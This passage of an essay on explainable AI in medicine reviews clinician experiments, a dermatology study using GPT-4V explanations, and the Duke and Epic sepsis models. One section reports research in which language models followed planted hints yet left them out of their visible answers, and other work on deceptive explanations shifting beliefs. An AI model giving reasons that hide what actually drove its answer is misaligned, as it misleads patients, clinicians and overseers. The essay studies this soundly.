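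With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the model's predictions, so they stopped looking at them. Another found the explanations of little use and said proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is close to London's view of medicines.

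Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. Some of the variation may be chance, and some of the improvement may come from practice, because the explanations always came in the last round. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it. But if clinicians do react this differently, a hospital can't assume that explanations will help each of its doctors just because they help on average.

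### What 51 imaging studies found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that analyse medical images. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found that decisions got worse.

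Some of the improvements in the review came from the models' predictions rather than their explanations. One study that the review counts as positive tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not significant, and 31% of the changes it prompted were wrong.

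Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations help, two found that they do harm, one found no difference, and one had mixed results. Many of the 51 studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The largest had 118 participants, so the review includes neither Jabbour's experiment nor the one at Johns Hopkins.

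One of the eight studies took place in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received a model's predictions and heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. They apparently relied on the model too little, and the heat maps didn't solve that problem either.

Doctors may not look more closely at an AI's explanations when its advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors decided how much fluid and medication to give simulated intensive care patients with sepsis, and some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues reported that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations for unsafe advice than to those for safe advice.

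The two studies with good results on safety both made clinicians compare alternatives, one by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples are more promising than heat maps because they make clinicians think actively. This is plausible, but the two studies had only 10 and 16 participants. Comparison images also did worse than marked regions at Johns Hopkins, and Nicolson and colleagues found no significant benefit from matched examples. Perhaps examples help mainly when they include evidence against the model's answer, which a single typical image of the proposed disease does not provide.

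### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Another possible remedy is to train doctors to question a model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

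About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% for physicians given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm on the other three vignettes, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice as large. The course evidently didn't protect the physicians fully, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

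The same group then tested accuracy cues, a remedy that doesn't involve explaining the model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

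A warning light is easier to use than a heat map because it signals directly that the advice may be wrong, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to work that out from a bright patch on the bones. But the trial may overstate how well such warnings would work in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one ChatGPT makes on its own, because they might make the same mistake. If they did, the light would be green and could make the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis. An average over all six vignettes also can't show whether the cues made physicians more selective or just more cautious, which would have led them to reject some good advice too.

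## Skin diagnoses explained by a language model

The researchers who ran these experiments hoped explanations would help clinicians judge a model's advice. A developer may also add an explanation just to get people to accept the advice. *Importance of Interpretability* lists this as a reason for interpretability, since a machine may have to "persuade" people before it can do its job.

The chapter's example is Molnar's robot vacuum cleaner, Doge. When Doge gets stuck on the bathroom carpet, its message that it needs an even surface is enough for him to trust it. He imagines that the full explanation might include a low battery, a faulty wheel and a bug that sends the machine back to the same spot. He warns that the explainer's goal may be to create trust, while the listener wants to understand. With a vacuum cleaner, that goal is really the manufacturer's. The mismatch hardly matters here,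 because Molnar and the manufacturer both want the floor cleaned. It would matter if the message about the carpet kept him from finding out that the wheel needed repair.

### Explanations with nothing in them

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic experiment on empty reasons. A researcher approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the researcher had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

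| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and her colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content, and start thinking when agreeing would inconvenience them. But the groups were small. For the small favour, 14 out of 15 people agreed when given an empty reason, compared with nine when given none. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) repeated these requests in two studies, with 42 and 96 people, and didn't reproduce the result in either. It also found that people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they were evidently paying attention to the reason.

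In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to use the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten read what the app supposedly calculated from the details and how certain it was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. Participants also gave similar trust ratings for empty and real explanations, although all 30 had a background in IT.

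With ten people in a group, the difference between none and four could be chance. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised "the best result" from the recommended meal, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Still, Eiband and colleagues make a useful recommendation that other experiments compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Otherwise nobody can tell whether people responded to the explanation's content or just to its presence.

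Poor explanations can also make people trust a system less. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess which Eurovision songs had done well, with advice from an AI. Fewer people followed the advice when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none.

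### Lay people judging moles

Language models can write much more convincing explanations than "because the algorithm calculated it". Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how such explanations affected 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with the help of a model's diagnosis. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten of them (83.3%), close to its real accuracy. Everyone saw the diagnosis and the model's confidence. One group saw nothing else. Others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read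 images.

On average, the advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group.

| Shown with the diagnosis | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures from the published article for the written reasons, and for the bare diagnosis when the model was wrong.

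Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people follow the model. After statistical adjustment, written reasons reduced people's performance by 4.8 points more than the bare diagnosis did when the model was wrong (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Their overall advantage over the bare diagnosis was not significant.

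Whether the written reasons help on balance depends on how often the model is right. If a is the model's accuracy and the effects in the table stay constant, the change in people's accuracy is:

with written reasons: 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

with the bare diagnosis: 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

At 83.3%, these come to about 7.7 and 4.7 points. They are equal when a is 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%, and below that the written reasons do worse than the bare diagnosis. But by then neither is any use. The bare diagnosis makes people less accurate than they would be alone if the model is right less than about 63% of the time, and the written reasons do so below about 61%. So if average accuracy were all that mattered, a developer with a model worth using would always add the text. (The effects probably wouldn't stay constant, since people who knew that a model was often wrong might follow it less.)

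Average accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because it treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Almost all the improvement came from harmless moles, where people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points, sparing them some needless worry. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the advice helped them find cancer.

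When the model was wrong, its written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were more confident in their wrong answers with this text than with other kinds of help, and found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The quality of the text seems to have mattered little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the model was right, poorly rated written reasons still helped people 11.7 points more than poorly rated heat maps did.

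Xu and colleagues didn't include a group that read text with no medical content, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from that content. The participants also had little at stake, since they were judging photographs of strangers. Someone worried about their own mole might read more carefully, as people at the copying machine seemed to do when asked for a large favour.

Experiments on other tasks support the main result. In a study of 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). Experience with AI may offer some protection. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people given written explanations switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time if they had no experience of AI and 36.9% of the time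 if they did. But bar charts misled the experienced group more often (59.0%), so they had not become sceptical of explanations in general.

### Physicians on a harder task

The 153 physicians had to name the disease themselves, typing up to three diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 conditions. The model was correct about 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of the photographs. The model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The bare diagnosis helped most (25.8 points) and the written reasons least (17.7), though the difference was not significant. When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw.

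Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they check an explanation against what they know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. That is plausible, but accuracy is a weak test of it. Physicians who are right about one photograph in nine can't get much less accurate. Suppose a physician thinks that a rash is psoriasis, the model's answer is eczema, and it is really Lyme disease. If she switches to eczema, she has deferred to the model, but her accuracy is unchanged because both answers are wrong. Lay people had only two answers to choose from and started at about 70% accuracy, so their accuracy fell whenever the model led them to abandon a correct answer. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment also started out accurate enough for a drop to show, and they did much worse with the biased models.

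The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant deferential if the participant got every case wrong that the model got wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But someone who knows little about skin disease would get those cases wrong without any advice, so this measure can count ignorance as deference. It may also exaggerate another finding, that deferential lay people were less accurate than other lay people before they saw the model's advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Getting even one of the model's errors right takes some skill or luck, so the definition itself puts weaker participants in the deferential group.

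Written reasons seemed to make physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, but not lay people's. Among physicians who saw them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 among physicians without AI. Digital Health Insights takes this to mean that physicians had a better sense of when to be confident, but the correlation appears to compare physicians with one another. If so, it shows that the better diagnosticians were more confident, not that they could tell which of their own answers were right. The p-value also implies that the correlation is based on only about 26 physicians. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes another study in which explanations made clinicians more confident than ordinary AI advice did, but no more accurate.

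There is little other evidence to settle such questions. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to images of skin cancer. Only three of the studies measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

The advice also appeared to make diagnosis fairer. The researchers had trained their models to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. The gap in accuracy between skin tones fell from 3.2 points to 1.7 among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians. But the researchers tested each gap separately, which doesn't establish that the change was more than chance.

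The result for physicians also depends on the model being right 79% of the time, which it was only because the researchers selected the photographs. Its average accuracy across the four main diseases was 47.8% on their full test set. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice from a model with 47.0% accuracy widened the gap between skin tones among primary care physicians. Their model might also widen that gap in ordinary use.

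### Seeing the advice first

Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the model's advice. Others saw the advice with the photograph, then reconsidered after the advice disappeared. Xu and colleagues expected the second arrangement to cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, but it did seem to affect deference. Among lay people, the share who deferred was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, though this was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, for those who read written reasons. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls this a weak point in the physicians' resistance. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 in each,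 so 19 points is only three or four people.

The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. This is easy to do and probably sensible, although there is little evidence for it here. Looking at the image first may not be enough, because the doctors in the Johns Hopkins experiment did that and their diagnoses were still mostly wrong when the advice was wrong. Writing down a diagnosis first might make it easier for doctors to notice when they disagree with the advice.

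### Reasons for another model's answer

The written reasons in this experiment could not be faithful, because GPT-4V had not made the diagnosis. A separate image classifier made it. The researchers then sent the photograph and the classifier's answer to GPT-4V and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis. If x is the photograph, f the classifier and g GPT-4V, then:

diagnosis = f(x)

explanation = g(x, f(x))

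The classifier gives GPT-4V only its diagnosis. Suppose two classifiers label the same photograph as melanoma, one because of the lesion's uneven border and the other because a doctor has marked the skin with purple ink. GPT-4V gets the same input in both cases, so its explanation can't show which classifier relied on the ink, and it would describe the real reason for either diagnosis only by chance.

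The instructions also presented the diagnosis as settled and told GPT-4V to list only reasons for it, so it had no opportunity to object. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V supported the mistake with "The shape of one half does not match the other half". According to Xu and colleagues, the text rarely invented features, but it often relied on ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. A reader could therefore compare it with the photograph, find that it seemed correct, and still accept the wrong diagnosis. The text was probably even more convincing to the lay participants because the researchers had just taught them a standard checklist for melanoma and had told GPT-4V to follow the same one.

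Different instructions might have changed the results. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound more confident. Requiring the model to also give the evidence against the diagnosis might have alerted people to some of the errors.

### When a model explains its own answer

People who ask a chatbot about a mole usually get the diagnosis and the reasons from the same model. This makes a faithful explanation possible, but the model could still produce its reasons separately from whatever determined the diagnosis. Sarkar (2024) suggests calling such statements "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

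Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes what it would take for this reasoning to be faithful. Information from the prompt P has to reach the answer A through the written reasoning C:

P → C → A

If the model gets from P to A directly, the reasoning may look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it. One way to check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes such tests on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it.

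Another way to test a model's explanation is to plant a misleading hint in the question, such as a suggestion that the user prefers a particular answer. If the model follows the hint, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to 12 models that write long private reasoning before a shorter visible answer. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, the hint came up in the private reasoning but not in the visible answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the models would have given the same wrong answer without the hint, so not every omission hides a real cause, but this can't fully explain the large differences between models.

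Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* reports an earlier study in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A patient who saw the model mention harmful hints might wrongly assume that it would mention everything that influenced its answer.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question. The two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as those from pairs of runs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. If nearly the same argument can precede both "yes" and "no", it probably doesn't determine the answer. But a general measure of similarity could miss one decisive sentence in a long text.

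Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that these self-explanations are faithful but also argues that the existing tests don't suit them. One reason is that language models can give different answers and explanations when they receive the same input twice, and this randomness may look like unfaithfulness in a test. Still, the self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested did help predict a model's answers in similar cases. It makes sense for someone with a mole to treat a chatbot's reasons as claims about the mole that a doctor can check. Those reasons are much weaker evidence of how the chatbot reached its answer.

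### Persuasion and manipulation

Patients value explanations. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (Guo and Chen, 2025), 249 people evaluated medical consultations with an AI, a physician or a physician working with AI. They rated all three higher when the diagnosis was explained. This can matter for health because a patient who doesn't believe a correct diagnosis may not follow the treatment.

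In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) studied how explanations affect patients when a diagnosis changes, asking 80 students to play patients of a simulated system called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms, and later corrected this to coeliac disease. Some students saw a weekly chart of how likely each disease was, with reasons. They were more satisfied than the others, mainly while the diagnosis was changing. Other students read at the start that MediBot begins with the most likely disease and can be wrong. This did not make them more satisfied during the change, but they understood the system better at the end.

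Both explanations seem legitimate, since they gave patients accurate information about how sure to be. But a satisfaction score alone couldn't distinguish them from reassurance that kept patients believing a wrong diagnosis. An explanation that changes people's minds isn't necessarily a good one either. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

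Manipulation is clearest when someone designs an explanation to deceive users for another party's benefit. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) calls this a dark pattern. A dark pattern can use only true statements. Suppose a clinic that charges for removing moles adjusts its software to write whatever reasons lead the most patients to book. Every sentence about an uneven border could be true, but the software would include it because it increases bookings, not because the border suggests cancer.

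A dermatologist may also point to the same border to persuade a reluctant patient to have a biopsy, but she mentions it because it is evidence of cancer, and the biopsy will show whether she was right. The lay people in the experiment could check the border but not the diagnosis. The experiment also shows that persuasion can mislead without any intention to deceive. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written reasons raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. An explanation that served patients would influence people much more when the diagnosis was correct than when it was wrong.

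Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when it gave sources they could look up. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health system should sometimes tell people plainly not to rely heavily on its answer, and should help them arrive at the doctor's with questions rather than a diagnosis. Current tools may not help much with that. Lutton (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people identified skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% without it, but the tool did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

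## A hospital sepsis alert adopted without explanations

Most participants in the experiments so far judged cases that researchers had prepared, and no patient depended on their answers. In a hospital, trust in a model forms over months, among people who have to work together. In November 2018, the emergency department at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system, without any explanations of its predictions. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how they built the system and persuaded staff to use it.

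Roughly 20% of the hospital's inpatients develop sepsis, and about 10% of those patients die in the hospital. An earlier warning system had failed to help. It put pop-ups in patients' records, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the pop-ups.

### From a score to a phone call

The model uses a patient's age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Staff take these measurements at irregular times, so the first part of the model estimates their values at regular intervals and how uncertain each estimate is. The second part, a recurrent neural network, processes these estimates in chronological order. Every hour, it scores how likely the patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The training data came from about 42,000 stays at Duke.

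A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after patients who suddenly get worse, monitored the whole emergency department remotely on a tablet. It showed a coloured card for each patient: black for those who already met the criteria for sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. The emergency doctors never saw the score. When a card was black or red, the nurse phoned the senior doctor, who decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse checked that the staff completed each step of the treatment. Duke's clinicians thought this follow-up mattered most, because they blamed most failures in sepsis care on missed steps after detection.

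A red card meant a score above 60%, but only 20% of the patients above that threshold had sepsis. A doctor who read the score as a probability would have greatly overestimated the risk. An explanation of how the model calculated the score wouldn't have corrected this mistake. People could find it only by counting how many patients with such scores had sepsis.

### Why the team left out explanations

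The team left out explanations mainly because hospitals treat sepsis by a standard protocol whatever its cause, so knowing why a patient was at risk would not change the treatment. Experts also disagree about what counts as sepsis, so an explanation would have no agreed account of the illness to match. The team also doubted that existing methods could reliably show users how a recurrent network works. Sendak and colleagues add that doctors use blood tests without knowing how the laboratory produces the results, an argument similar to London's about medicines.

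The point about treatment is only partly convincing. With four false alarms for every true one, the doctor's hardest decision was whether the patient had sepsis at all, and a reason might have helped with that. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. One nurse described doctors asking why a patient who didn't look septic was high risk. The nurse couldn't answer, because the app showed only the colour the model had assigned.

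Because the alert came without an explanation, the nurses read the patient's record before phoning the doctor, so they could mention details such as a cough or a blood test the doctor had already ordered. Sendak and colleagues had not planned for this. They conclude that clinical decisions need to be justified even though a model's outputs don't need to be explainable, and that getting from an output to a justified decision takes a lot of work.

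A nurse explaining a red card, like GPT-4V writing reasons for another model's skin diagnoses, had no way to tell what had produced the output. But the researchers had told GPT-4V to support the diagnosis, whereas a nurse who found that the record didn't support the alert could tell the doctor so. Her reading of the record still wasn't fully independent, because she had seen the red card first.

### What staff relied on instead

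The developers tried to earn trust by testing the model where staff would use it. It had an AUC of 0.943 on six months of visits to Duke's emergency department. It then ran silently for three months. Its first users during that period were four clinicians who had helped design it. Clinicians also reviewed patients' records to choose the threshold for a red card, and the team presented successes and failures at staff meetings.

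Staff also received a one-page sheet modelled on a drug label. It gave the model's purpose and test results, warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and stated that the model does not explain its high scores. An outside board monitored safety. The clinical team set targets for improvement and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. The developers stayed responsible for running the system after the launch.

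These efforts worked better with the nurses than with the physicians. The nurses told Sandhu that the model was accurate and that they had come to trust it by seeing it assess patients correctly. They had also received data on the programme's success. The physicians trusted it less, and one said that at least two patients had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Several asked for feedback on cases that they had missed and the model had caught. They were asking for evidence of accuracy more than for an explanation.

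Another physician complained of getting a call about the patient an hour after every order for blood cultures. That is plausible, since the model updates every hour and doctors order cultures when they suspect an infection. If the physician was right, some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors' own suspicions, much as a model might detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it. The physician had no way to confirm that the orders were raising the scores. A faithful explanation could have confirmed it, and so could a tester who removed the order from the record and compared the scores.

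The alert could be useful even when physicians doubted it, because some said they still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Trusting the alert didn't always lead to a quick response, since nurses sometimes waited for more information before phoning, which used up some of the time the model was supposed to save. The interviews may make the programme look better than it was, because four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop it and several of the study's authors were named as inventors of the model.

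### Whether patients did better

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* states that the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of the standard sepsis treatment after the launch. HIMSS, a health technology organisation, reports that Duke's death rate from sepsis fell by 31%, but the page with this figure gives no comparison group and promotes a certification scheme that Duke had taken part in.

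A death rate can fall this much even if no additional patients survive. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 1,000 patients a year and 80 of them die, a rate of 8%. It then introduces an alert, and doctors also diagnose 450 patients with milder sepsis whom they would previously have missed and who would have recovered anyway. The same 80 deaths among 1,450 patients give a rate of 5.5%, which is 31% lower. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole fall at Duke, but a simple comparison of rates before and after can't rule it out.

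According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, two other Duke emergency departments started using the system in June 2019, seven months after the first. Researchers should be able to get better evidence by comparing how death rates changed at the three sites during those months. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the rollout but presents no data on its clinical impact. The team had registered a study of that impact in advance, which is listed as completed in Duke University's registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. The study covered all adult patients, so it had no comparison group that went without the alert at the same time.

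Even a clear fall in deaths wouldn't show that the model had caused it, because Duke also assigned nurses to make sure that patients got every step of their treatment. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model*, found that deaths were lower after two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego introduced an alert for nurses based on a different sepsis model. It is hard to credit the model there as well, because this too was a before-and-after comparison, and it ran through part of the COVID-19 pandemic.

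The evidence is firmer that the Duke model's accuracy carries over to other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 emergency visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

### The sepsis model that came with the records software

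Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, included a sepsis model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that its AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It also raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

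A hospital could lower the threshold to catch more of these patients, but that would cause more false alarms and leave the AUC unchanged. (The gap between 0.63 and Duke's 0.943 exaggerates the difference between the two models, because the studies used different patients and definitions of sepsis.)

An explanation attached to each alert would not have helped the 1,709 missed patients, because the model raised no alert for them. It might have helped doctors dismiss some of the false alarms. An explanation of the whole model could have been more useful if it had shown that the score depended heavily on what doctors had already ordered. A score like that can warn doctors after they have begun to suspect sepsis, when the warning is of little use. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found signs of this dependence in 2024. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole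 hospital stay, but only 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted just those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

An outside test would therefore have protected patients better than explanations, but only if hospitals had run it before relying on the model and the testers had measured at the right moment. A test that counted every prediction would have made the model look good. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, contrasts the Epic model's poor results in independent tests with those of Sepsis Watch, and notes that strong results across several health systems are still uncommon.

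### What clinicians say they want

Recent interviews suggest that clinicians also put accuracy first, though they find uses for explanations that developers may not intend. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with explanations from two methods that disagreed. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method didn't list that sign. For another, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

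The disagreement didn't trouble the clinicians much as long as the prediction was accurate. One senior nurse said they would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to staff to work out what was wrong. The nurse's approach treats an alert as a prompt to examine the patient and the explanation as a suggestion about where to start, which is a sensible way to use explanations that may not be faithful. But the researchers chose only cases where the prediction was right, so the study can't show whether conflicting explanations would make clinicians doubt a false alarm.

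Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as people get used to it. This fits what the nurses at Duke said about learning to trust the model through experience. But Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person once, about a tool that none of the interviewees had used at work, so they recorded only predictions of how trust would change.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five Danish psychologists try out a model that uses questionnaires to suggest which of four treatments a patient needs. One invented patient feared bridges and heights but scored low on every questionnaire. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to an answer that several of the psychologists had overlooked, in which the patient said he had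 a specific phobia. An explanation like this is valuable because the clinician can immediately check it against the record without having to trust the model.

The psychologists also trusted the model more when it agreed with them. One of them saw the weakness in this, saying "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". They would let the model send clear cases on to an interview but not reject anyone, and they wanted it to consider what patients wrote in their own words. Even after seeing the explanations, they wanted evidence that its predictions were valid.

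Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina a mock-up that rated patients' risk of treatment failure. They report that clinicians wanted explanations mainly when a prediction differed from their own view. This is plausible, but the evidence they print is one clinician's remark that they probably wouldn't click for an explanation if they agreed with the prediction. A clinician with this habit would never look at the explanation when she and the model made the same mistake.

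Others in the study wanted explanations to act on, whether or not they were surprised. One clinician imagined a 67% risk of failure, with 15 points coming from homelessness, and said that a social worker could then try to find the patient housing. Housing may well help, but the mock-up's explanations came from LIME, which describes the model's behavior and can't show how much the risk would fall if the patient had a home.

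Interviews are a good way to uncover misreadings like this one and practical obstacles such as a phone call that interrupts a resuscitation, but they are weak evidence of what clinicians will do when an alert is wrong. Doctors in the Johns Hopkins experiment found two kinds of explanation about equally useful, although one made them follow advice more readily. To learn how its staff respond to alerts, a hospital could record each doctor's judgement before and after an alert and compare both with the patient's outcome.

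### The American rule on reviewable reasons

Companies have another motive for offering reasons. In the United States, doing so can help keep software from being regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as test results and diagnoses, and must not analyse images or signals. It must also be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. A company can sell software that meets these conditions without first seeking permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

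The "basis" covers more than the inputs that mattered most. In 2022 guidance, the FDA recommended that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it did in clinical studies. Much of this resembles Duke's one-page sheet. The rule still relies on professionals to catch bad advice when they can review the reasons for it, and the clinicians who saw Jabbour's heat maps mostly didn't. A company could also benefit under the rule from adding a plausible explanation to a model that would have done badly in an independent test.

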